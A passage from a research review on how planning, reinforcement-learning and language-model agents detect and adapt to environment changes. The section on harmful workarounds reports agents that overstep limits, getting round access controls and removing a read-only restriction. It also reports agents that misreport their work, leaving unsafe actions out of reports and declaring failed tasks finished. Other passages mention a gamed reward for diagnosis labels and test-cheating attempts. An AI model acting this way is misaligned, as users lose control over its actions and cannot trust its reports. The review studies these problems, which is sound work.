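One way to confine learning to a small part is to give the agent an explicit model and let it edit single entries. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe an agent framework called HYDRA that does this. Its designers write a model of the world in PDDL+, a planning language that covers the agent's actions and also things that happen without it, such as a ball falling under gravity. HYDRA then works as follows:

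1. It makes a plan with the model, carries it out, and records what happens.
2. It simulates the same actions in the model and measures how far the prediction was from the recording.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it generates possible repairs, each of which raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed amount.
4. It simulates the recorded actions again with each repair and measures the difference.
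5. It adds further changes to the most promising repair, preferring repairs that predict well and contain few changes.
6. When the difference falls below the threshold, it adopts the repair and plans with the new model.

The measure of difference is:

inconsistency = (1 / n) × Σ γ<sup>i</sup> × distance between observed state i and predicted state i

Here n is the length of the recording and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so early differences get more weight. Small errors in sensing and rounding build up over time and would otherwise dominate the score.

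A simplified cart without a pole shows how the search proceeds. Suppose the model gives the cart a mass of 1 kg, but somebody has increased the cart's actual mass to 10 kg. The agent pushes with a force of 10 newtons for 0.2 seconds, and the cart moves 2 cm.

| Mass in the model | Predicted movement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 20 cm | 18 cm |
| 2 kg | 10 cm | 8 cm |
| 5 kg | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| 10 kg | 2 cm | 0 cm |

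Each extra kilogram reduces the error, so the search keeps trying higher masses. The agent needs so few encounters mainly because it can test every candidate against the same recording, without pushing the cart again.

Mohan and colleagues made this change in CartPole++, a version of the pole-balancing task in which the agent can push in four directions. They ran the test ten times, with 30 episodes in each run, and increased the cart's mass tenfold after the seventh episode. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two DQN agents, one of which kept learning. After the change, the planners' performance fell to about 40 per cent and the DQN agents' to about 20 per cent. HYDRA recovered to about 100 per cent in as few as six episodes. The DQN agent that kept learning reached only about 40 per cent after 300 episodes.

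An episode lasts at most four seconds of simulated time, so HYDRA needed as little as 24 seconds of balancing. In one case it changed its value for the cart's mass from 1 to 10 and left the other values unchanged, so engineers can also read the correction as a diagnosis.

The researchers sped up the search by allowing each repair to change only one of the model's 14 adjustable numbers. This cut the time from 19 seconds, for a search that considered combinations of changes, to 1.3 seconds. Each number can go up or down, so there are 28 possible single changes and more than ten trillion sequences of nine changes. Both searches are too slow to save a pole that is already falling, so the repair helps in the next episode.

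The comparison with DQN is not quite fair, because HYDRA's designers gave it the laws of motion and a list of adjustable numbers that included the cart's mass, while the DQN agents had to learn everything from rewards. The result shows how much the right prior knowledge helps an agent, much as Dubey's games do for people.

Even with this knowledge, several repairs may fit one recording. In the simplified example, a push of 1 newton on a 1 kg cart would also move it 2 cm. When Mohan and colleagues made the agent's pushes four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes adopted a wrong repair after one episode and corrected it after more episodes. A wrong repair can work for the current task but cause errors later, for instance if the agent has to judge how hard the cart would hit a wall.

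With gravity at about twice its normal strength, HYDRA performed almost as well as before and left its model alone. At about eight times normal strength, HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but this could not help because no available push was strong enough to control the pole.

The results in two other games were mixed. In Science Birds, a copy of Angry Birds, gravity increased after the seventh episode, and HYDRA did not recover until the 28th, with large differences between the five runs. In the pogo-stick task, trees began to produce more wood, and HYDRA corrected its model after a single episode, which an agent that learned only from failures would not have done. It then used fewer actions, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000.

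### RAPid-Learn: learning only the missing action

HYDRA changes numbers in a model, which does not help if the agent has to take an action it has no description for. To handle such cases, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) combined planning with reinforcement learning in *RAPid-Learn*, and tested the method on a grid-world version of the pogo-stick task. The US defence research agency DARPA partly funded both HYDRA and RAPid-Learn.

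In one test, rubber came only from a new kind of tree. The agent had to stand one block away from it, place a tap in between, and then extract the rubber. Its planning language had no way to express "one block away", so no amount of planning could have produced this solution. RAPid-Learn finds it as follows:

1. The agent follows its plan until an action fails to have its expected effect.
2. It starts reinforcement learning for that action alone. In each practice episode, it repeats the plan up to the point of failure and then experiments.
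3. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can finish the task, and loses 350 if it gets the expected effect but has made the task impossible, for example by wasting wood. Every other step costs one point.
4. It favours actions that are new or that have just failed, and it sometimes starts its experiments next to a new object.
5. Once the new skill works reliably, the agent stores it and resumes the plan.

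The researchers compared three versions of RAPid-Learn with two agents that had learned the original task by reinforcement learning and kept learning after the change. One agent reused its old policy, and the other, called actor-critic transfer, also reused its estimates of each state's value. The table shows the average number of steps each agent took to adapt. The RAPid-Learn figures are for the version that favoured the actions it had tried least.

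| Change | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| Two changes at once: trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| Agent must scrape planks from trees instead of cutting logs | 6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |
| Crafting table on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
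| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | Failed | Failed |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times faster than actor-critic transfer in the tests where both succeeded. It then completed the task in 86 to 98 per cent of episodes. In the plank test, the slower agents were slightly more reliable after adapting, succeeding in 93 and 94 per cent of episodes against RAPid-Learn's 86. Guided exploration did not always help, since a version that explored at random in the same test needed only 1,720 steps and succeeded more often.

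These were large improvements in 2022, but thousands of steps is still far more than a few encounters. At one action per second, 2,350 steps would take 39 minutes and 28,500 would take almost eight hours.

### Trying the cheap repairs first

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes a later architecture that uses RAPid-Learn's reinforcement learning only after a series of quicker repairs has failed. If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects its description of the action and makes a new plan. If the action has no effect, the agent can repeat it in case it failed by chance, then test whether a condition is missing, such as holding a tool. Next it tries other actions on the same object, or the same action on a similar object.

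In 2024, independent evaluators tested the architecture on 288 changes to a more complicated pogo-stick game with traders and a rival. They kept 72 of the changes secret from the developers, which makes this a better test than one where the same people design both the changes and the agent.

After a change, the agent completed 64.4 per cent of the tasks without reinforcement learning and 66.6 per cent with it. The evaluators ran each version only once, so this small gain could be chance. The gain was larger on four changes that the developers chose because simpler repairs could not solve them. Success rose from 0 to 59 per cent on one of these and from 5 to 10 per cent on another.

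Success also depended heavily on the type of change. The basic agent completed 83 per cent of tasks after a new object appeared but only 41 per cent after a change to the whole environment, such as wind. Many of the successes may not have required any learning, since some changes barely affected the task.

Adding components did not always help. Goel and colleagues also built a model of how other characters normally behave, so that the agent could notice when they changed. The agent with both this model and reinforcement learning completed only 61.9 per cent of tasks. The researchers suspect that the agent's experiments altered how the other characters behaved, and that the model then detected this as another change, which led to more experiments.

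In one test, a new kind of tree, the birch, appeared alongside the familiar oaks but gave no rubber. The agent learned to chop down every birch so that the planner had only oaks to choose from. This was a clever solution in the game, but it would be worrying if a household robot simplified its plans by removing whatever confused it.

### WorldCloner: updating rules and practising in imagination

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns its own rules instead of receiving them from a designer. Each rule specifies the conditions in which an action has a particular effect, and the agent updates its rules after every observation.

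Suppose the agent is in a corridor of numbered squares, and one of its rules states that "forward" moves it one square on squares 2 to 6. After its next move, it does one of four things:

- If it moves forward from square 5, the rule was right, and nothing changes.
- If it moves forward from square 7, it widens the rule to squares 2 to 7.
- If something blocks it on square 4, it splits the rule into squares 2 to 3 and 5 to 6, and adds a rule that "forward" has no effect on square 4.
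- If no existing rule resembles what happened, it creates a new one for that exact situation.

When a rule suddenly fails, the failure alerts the agent to a change and lets it correct the rule. But the agent chooses its actions with a neural network, which cannot change so quickly. WorldCloner uses the corrected rules to simulate experiences in the changed world, then trains the network on a mixture of simulated and real ones. This is similar to how the hippocampus is thought to replay episodes for the cortex, except that WorldCloner can simulate events that have not happened.

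Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner in a small grid world where, for example, a door that had opened with a yellow key came to need a blue one. WorldCloner adapted with fewer real interactions than either agents without a world model or agents whose world model was a neural network.

Practising in imagination reduces the need for real trials only once the agent has discovered the relevant fact. When the yellow key fails, the agent can correct the rule for yellow keys, but simulation cannot reveal that the blue key now works, so the agent has to try it at least once. In another test, lava became safe to walk on, and an agent that has learned to avoid lava may never find this out.

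Learning from a single observation is also risky when an action doesn't always have the same effect. WorldCloner can represent a sticky lock by keeping several possible effects for one action, but a single failure isn't enough to determine whether the lock is sticky or somebody has replaced it.

### From numbers to programs: Coltrane and later work

HYDRA can change only the numbers its designers chose. In 2025, Bryan Loyall and colleagues described Coltrane, which represents the rules of its world as an ordinary computer program. When its predictions fail, Coltrane looks for a small edit to the program that would explain the observations. The edit can change a number or add a new condition or effect. Coltrane then plans by simulating many possible futures with the edited program.

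The preference for small edits follows from Bayes' rule if larger edits are less probable in advance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each edit makes a program 100 times less probable. One program has a single edit and gives the latest observation a probability of 0.2. Another has three edits and predicts the observation with certainty. The comparison is:

- One edit: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002
- Three edits: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.000001

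The simpler program is 2,000 times more probable. But each further observation of the same kind favours the complicated one by a factor of five, so the complicated one would become more probable after five more. The agent can therefore act on a simple explanation at once and abandon it later if the evidence requires.

Loyall and colleagues reported that Coltrane accurately identified several kinds of change and restored its performance to the original level or better, both in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. Although its designers did not have to anticipate the changes, they still had to write the original program.

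PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to write many small programs that each describe one regularity, then combines their predictions. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and the models were good enough to plan with on new levels. In 2026, Singh and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could revise a failed strategy without an explicit world model.

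### Why is reinforcement learning from scratch too slow?

An agent that starts learning from scratch has to find a useful sequence of actions mostly by chance. If it has ten possible actions and must choose the right five in order, a random attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries on average. If it already knows four of the five, it succeeds once in ten. Learning only the missing action is therefore much faster, and the advantage grows with the length of the task.

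Rewards also contain little information. A DQN agent that drops the pole learns that its recent actions were bad, but not that the cart has become heavier. It has to learn the effects of the extra mass separately for many positions and speeds, whereas HYDRA can improve all its predictions by correcting the mass in its model.

The agent also cannot learn faster just by making bigger changes to its network, because that causes catastrophic forgetting. Starting from the old policy instead of an untrained one helps when most of the old policy is still right, but the agent may keep choosing the action that no longer works. In the RAPid-Learn tests, the two agents that continued from an earlier policy still needed tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

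### Do agents trained across many worlds escape this objection?

An agent can do its slow learning in advance. If it trains in many different worlds, the best policy is a general method of finding out which world it is in and acting accordingly, rather than any fixed behaviour. When something changes later, the agent can adapt using its memory of recent observations, without changing its network.

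DeepMind's AdA, published in 2023, is the clearest example of an agent that corrects its knowledge after a few encounters. It trained in a simulated 3D environment with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, which varied in layout, objects, goals and rules. On new tasks, AdA experimented, remembered what worked, and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

The approach has also worked on real robots. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in simulations that varied in friction, size, gravity and other properties. The hand could still turn the cube with a rubber glove on or with two of its fingers tied together, although the simulations had included neither. However, the hand solved the cube in only 20 per cent of attempts from the hardest starting positions, and its training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

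In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to prepare about 13,000 ways of walking, varying the robot's behaviour rather than its environment. After they damaged a leg, the real robot tried a promising gait, used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits, and tried another. In less than two minutes, it found a gait that worked, without diagnosing the damage.

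These agents adapt quickly when the event happens, so the objection that reinforcement learning is too slow does not apply to them. But their speed depends on how well their training covers what happens later, so the problem of design scope remains. Goel, Shukla and colleagues argued in 2022 that such methods suit new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks and fail when the environment changes suddenly. AdA and the robot hand weaken the second claim, since both coped with conditions they had not met before. The robot hand coped with a glove that was not part of its training, although the glove altered friction and touch, which the simulations had varied in other ways. Nobody has shown that such an agent can cope with a kind of change unlike anything in its training.

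Training across many worlds can still help an agent detect a change, because it gives the agent some estimate of what it would observe if the world had changed. A designer could combine this training with explicit repair of the agent's model, so that the agent uses the trained policy for its first response and the corrected model for the next encounter.

### Repairs that depend on hand-built models and harmless practice

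Most of these methods work only if the designers have described the world in suitable terms. For example, HYDRA has no number for wind. If a steady wind blew the cart to the right, HYDRA might infer that its pushes to the right had become stronger and its pushes to the left weaker. That would predict the cart's movement well when the agent pushed, but badly when it waited. Mohan and colleagues set the alarm threshold and the size of each possible change by hand for every game. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle entirely new concepts.

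The tests were also fairly easy, because the changes to the CartPole++ and Science Birds worlds happened between episodes, one at a time, and lasted until the end of the run. On a real street, several things may change at once. If a change is brief, such as a gust of wind, an agent could repair its model just as the wind stops and then have to undo the repair.

In nearly all of the tests, the agent can fail and start again. A fallen pole does no harm, and RAPid-Learn has to restart the task many times to practise. Goel and colleagues warn that if actions are irreversible and the agent cannot restart, its own experiments could make the task impossible to complete. HYDRA needs the fewest real trials because it learns from a recording, but the first recording may be of an accident.

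An agent can practise in its repaired model and try only the most promising action in reality. This works if the model predicts danger accurately, which is hardest to ensure just after the model has proved wrong. The agent can also learn from other agents' recorded failures, as fleets of self-driving cars already do.

### Keeping the knowledge that still works

A repair can also destroy useful knowledge. If HYDRA changes the cart's mass from 1 to 10 and the original cart later returns, it has to detect the change and search again. The research on latent causes suggests it would be better to keep both versions of the model and infer which one applies. A delivery robot could then have one model for an empty trolley and another for a full one.

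RAPid-Learn already does something similar for skills. It keeps the original action and uses the learned one only when the original fails, so the old skill is still available if the world changes back. However, the agent must fail each time before it switches, which is harmless when it is extracting rubber but dangerous when it is braking on ice. An agent that stored the circumstances of the failure with the new skill could recognise them and switch before it failed again.

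Neural networks need other protections against forgetting. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a method that slows changes to the connections most important for earlier tasks, which let one network learn several Atari games in sequence. Other methods store examples of old tasks and mix them with new ones, as the theory of complementary learning systems would suggest. Goel and colleagues object that a robot may lack the memory to store such examples or the time to relearn from them. Agents such as AdA avoid overwriting old knowledge during a task because their networks stay fixed, but they lose what they have learned when their memory is cleared. They would still need a way to store it permanently to use it next time.

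## Do language-model agents notice and adapt when their environment changes?

HYDRA and RAPid-Learn could repair their knowledge because their designers had written much of it down. A language-model agent relies instead on what its model learned in training and on the record of the current task, so it has no such list of facts to edit. Its training text describes far more kinds of fault than any designer could list, so it may already have learned how to respond when something on a computer stops working. Singh and colleagues tested whether agents use this knowledge when nobody tells them that anything has changed.

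### Breaking an assumption on purpose

A random change to a computer makes a poor test, because it may not affect the agent at all or may make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated process that starts from runs in which an agent succeeded. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 plays every role in it:

1. An agent attempts a task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
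2. The model reads the attempts and lists assumptions that the instructions do not guarantee. They may concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it may do, or how programs behave.
3. The model proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a solution adapted to it. The goal and the test of success stay the same.
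5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. The adapted one must pass and the original one must fail.
6. An agent attempts the changed task eight times without any warning. AGNI keeps the change only if at least one attempt passes, every passing attempt dealt with the change, and no attempt tried to cheat the test.

In the earlier example of the read-only directory, AGNI would find that every successful attempt saved its results there, and would then remove write permission. The task is still solvable because an agent can restore that permission before saving the results. To adapt, the agent has to work out that the error comes from a missing permission and not, say, a full disk. Running the same command again will produce the same error.

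In one of the real tests, the agent had to start a server, but the nohup command failed to launch it. Nohup is commonly used to keep a program running in the background. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another attempt, it kept trying commands that used nohup, and the server never ran.

Some changes produce no error message. In another test, the agent had to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as "ERROR". AGNI had stored the files in a different text encoding, so ordinary searches returned zero matches. GPT-5.4-mini flagged the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and found the cause. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also flagged them in one attempt, but it repeated similar searches and concluded that the words were absent. The repeated searches added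 no evidence because they could not read the text either.

### How much does an undisclosed change reduce success?

Singh and colleagues measured how often each agent succeeded on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task when the instructions described the change but not how to handle it. They defined three quantities:

adaptation gap = success on original tasks − success on changed tasks

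disclosure gain = success when told of the change − success on changed tasks

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

In a hypothetical example, an agent might succeed on 90 per cent of the original tasks, 50 per cent of the changed tasks, and 80 per cent of the changed tasks when told of the change. Its adaptation gap would be 40 percentage points and its disclosure gain 30 points, so its recovery fraction would be 75 per cent.

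The researchers created 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three existing collections: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. The table shows their percentage success rates on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
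| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

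Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection. The average gap was smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, partly because the weaker models already had low success rates there. Mistral-Large-3 dropped by 14 points, two-thirds of its original success rate, while GPT-5.5 dropped by 9 points, about a tenth of its original rate. As a share of the original success rate, the average loss was 37 per cent on Endless Terminals, 41 per cent on TB-Lite and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

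Agents that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the environment changed and 12 points lower afterwards. An organisation choosing between them on an ordinary benchmark would have picked the agent that adapts worse.

AGNI designed the changes around GPT-5.5's strategies, but other models mostly shared them. Depending on the model and the collection, agents used the changed component in 91 to 99 per cent of attempts, and at most 2.7 per cent of successes came from attempts that never used it.

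These figures do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because AGNI selected every change for its ability to break a strategy. It also discarded changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which limits the difficulty of the test and may inflate GPT-5.5's results. Each task contained only one change, and the situation did not worsen while the agent was thinking, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies. GPT-5.5 also rated how likely the changes were to be possible in practice, and gave 72 per cent of them at least 4 out of 5. The tests included no Anthropic or Google models, and AI companies have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026.

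### Recognising a change without working out its cause

On Endless Terminals, telling agents about the change in advance recovered 71.7 per cent of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59 and 82 per cent for individual models. The agents therefore often knew how to handle a change once they knew what it was. This does not show that they had failed to notice the change when they were not told, because advance notice also spares an agent from having to diagnose the change and abandon a plan already under way.

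Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' attempts at the changed Endless Terminals tasks to find out where they went wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. When Grok-4.20 recognised a problem but did not successfully revise its strategy, it had usually failed to diagnose the cause. Better detection would not have helped much in those attempts, because the agent had already noticed the problem.

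In about 41 per cent of its attempts, Grok-4.20 at least once repeated an action that had just failed, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 completed the task in 64 per cent of attempts when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, compared with 20 per cent when it revised without one. Some of that difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to work around.

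Good adaptation took few extra steps. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models averaged less than one extra turn. Some attempts ended too soon. In 31 per cent of its attempts, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 is not entirely fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning (the text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts). The lack of reasoning may have contributed to Grok-4.20's poor result, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals, at 15 points.

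### Useful information that agents see and ignore

An environment can also contain unexpected help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two sets of tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs such as managing email, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution.

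The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's view and how often the agent then opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command. The ranges cover all three models tested: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a further-trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used or examined the solution |
|---|---|---|
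| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Results from Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents that saw a solution and did not use it mostly did not treat it as relevant, although a cautious agent might also avoid such a file because it could be a trap or because using it would be cheating. The researchers used GLM-4.7 to judge what GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 itself wrote in these attempts after seeing the solution. They checked 50 of the judgements by hand and found that the evidence given for them was correct. These judgements identified no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and the agent stated that it preferred its own approach in at most 5 per cent of the attempts. On the bug-fixing tasks, the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution in about 97 per cent of the attempts. However,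 a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its choice.

The agents could use the information. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the file in 37 per cent of attempts. This rose to 53 per cent when the researchers asked it, on first seeing the file, to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and to 95 per cent when the instructions told it to find and run the file. Giving the file a more obvious name made no difference on the bug-fixing tasks, even when the name was an instruction to read the file first.

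A tool can improve an agent's ordinary performance while making it less likely to notice something unexpected. On the bug-fixing tasks, giving GPT-OSS-120B a dedicated file editor raised its success rate from 47 to 51 per cent in one set-up but reduced its use of the planted solution from 17 to 11 per cent. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing without looking around first.

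This test measures something different from AGNI because a planted solution does not break the agent's plan, so the agent can ignore it and carry on. Similarly, the pupils of people busy with another task widened when a pattern of tones broke down but not when one emerged. The causes may differ, but in both cases an observation that contradicts nothing may not interrupt the task.

The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that language-model agents explore by varying their choices at random, whereas a curious agent would keep a predictive model of its surroundings and use it to decide what to investigate. The paper reports no experiments, but one of Engländer and colleagues' results fits its argument. Changing the setting that controls the randomness of GPT-OSS-120B's output had almost no effect on how often the model used the planted solutions.

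### Does more reasoning help?

More reasoning usually helped, but not for every model or task. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5 per cent at low effort to 61.9 per cent at high effort, and its adaptation gap shrank from 44 to 33 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22 to 35 per cent, but its gap shrank only from 53 to 49 points because it also did better on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 per cent, and fell to 70.8 per cent at high effort.

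Similarly, Engländer and colleagues found that high reasoning effort more than tripled GPT-OSS-120B's use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench, from 11 to 37 per cent of attempts. In AppWorld, its use stayed near zero at every effort level, possibly because the agent never reasoned about the solutions it saw.

### Can training teach agents to adapt?

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on terminal tasks, mainly with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing a task's test. The table gives the model's success rates in per cent on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

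| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, with practice at predicting the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| The same tasks in original and changed form | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
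| The same tasks in both forms, with the agent labelling each action's purpose | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the agent's success rate on both the original and the changed tasks, but widened the gap between them because it helped much more with the originals. However, a gap in percentage points can be misleading when the starting rates are so different. Before training, the agent's success rate on changed tasks was 20 per cent of its rate on the originals. This ratio was still 20 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning, but rose to 38 per cent when the agent also learned to predict the terminal's output. Predicting what a command will print gives the agent something to compare with the real result, which may make unexpected results more useful to it, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

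Training on changed environments more than doubled success on changed tasks compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and hardly affected success on the original ones. The benefit carried over only weakly to the harder TB-Lite collection, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7 to at most 5.0 per cent. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also improved, from 24.6 to 35.5 per cent on Endless Terminals.

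In the last version, the agent had to label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify before running it. This is a simple form of metareasoning, because the agent must first consider what kind of step is needed. Adding the labels without further training raised the success rate on changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent, and training with them raised it to 37.9 per cent.

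Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. In one version, the agent earned extra reward if it followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. With this reward, it used one of these labels soon after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent. However, the share of its commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The reward did not depend on whether the diagnosis was correct, so the agent could earn it without understanding the problem. Two other reward schemes improved the success rate by less than one percentage point.

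Engländer and colleagues tried to train agents to use unexpected information with three kinds of training examples, including runs in which files disappeared and later came back. None made the agents more likely to use the planted solutions. The outcomes may differ because Singh and colleagues' agent could rarely pass a changed task without responding to the change, so its rewards favoured adaptation. The studies also used different models and training methods, which makes it hard to identify the cause.

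The type of training data also mattered. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A Reasoning only on AppWorld tasks and another on a wider range of terminal tasks. On a single attempt, the narrowly trained agent solved 44 per cent of AppWorld tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the broadly trained agent. Over ten attempts, however, the broadly trained agent solved slightly more tasks. It also used a planted solution at least once on 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the narrowly trained agent. Narrow training seems to make an agent more reliable at a familiar approach but less likely to find another.

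Soar, a cognitive architecture, offers a different remedy for repeated failures. When it cannot choose its next action, it treats this as an impasse and sets up a subproblem to resolve it. It then stores the solution as a rule so that it need not repeat the search next time. Fan and Lan found no language-model agent in their review that combined all these steps. They propose the combination as an idea to test, without claiming that it would improve performance.

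### When adaptation becomes a harmful workaround

AGNI counts restoring write permission to a read-only directory as a success. In an office, somebody may have made the directory read-only for a good reason, so an agent that reports the obstacle and asks what to do may be behaving better than one that removes it. AGNI would record a failure for the agent that asks, because it did not finish the task. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task may involve harmful actions or break rules, and that their tests do not show whether an agent behaves safely.

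In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. The agents did something unsafe in 65 per cent of 2,000 attempts, such as searching well beyond the task or getting round access controls. They left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user, and more reasoning effort did not make unsafe behaviour less common.

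Unsafe attempts also tended to be longer than safe ones. Singh and colleagues found that agents that adapt better keep working for longer after a change, so the same persistence may both help an agent finish its task and lead it to overstep its authority. A preliminary analysis by Jha and colleagues suggests that cutting off long attempts would prevent unsafe behaviour but greatly reduce the number of completed tasks. A test of adaptation should therefore check whether the agent finished, how it got past the obstacle, and whether it told the user.

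### Does broad pretraining make fewer events unfamiliar?

Before language models are trained as agents, they learn from an enormous amount of text, including many explanations of file permissions, text encodings and installation settings. Most of the changes in Singh and colleagues' examples are therefore well-known computer faults that appear where the agent did not expect them. They are surprising but not novel, so they resemble the swapped pictures in the maze experiment more than pictures nobody has seen before.

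Pretraining seems to help with faults of this kind. GPT-5.5 completed between 72 and 80 per cent of the changed tasks without a hand-built model of the computer or any practice on the change. Telling agents what had changed closed most of the gap.

An agent can perform well on ordinary tasks yet fail to recognise a fault in use, even when it knows about that kind of fault. GPT-5.4-mini completed 94.5 per cent of the original Endless Terminals tasks but failed more than a third of the changed ones. Some of the habits that stop agents from adapting may come from pretraining. Engländer and colleagues found that an agent was less likely to use planted solutions when it had the file editor. Their own training had never included that tool, so they suspect that the habit came from earlier training.

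Neither study can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because neither compared models that differed only in their pretraining. Engländer and colleagues leave open whether later training suppresses an agent's curiosity or whether it never develops. This is hard to test, because a model that has only been pretrained cannot work as an agent.

AGNI also leaves out the events for which pretraining would help least. GPT-5.5 invents every change and must be able to overcome it, so the test excludes changes that no current model understands. Unfamiliar games, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, come closer to such changes. In these games, telling an agent what had changed might close much less of the gap, because the agent would still have to learn how to respond.

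## How can recognition and response be measured?

Anyone who tests how an agent handles unfamiliar events has to invent those events, and an event that the agent's designers know about is no longer unforeseen. The designers may prepare the agent for it unintentionally, for instance by including a feature that happens to represent it. According to Holder and colleagues, designers have often evaluated their own agents. Automation does not remove the problem, since a process such as AGNI can produce only changes that its underlying model can generate. But testers can at least keep the events secret from the agents' designers.

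### SAIL-ON: keeping the changes secret

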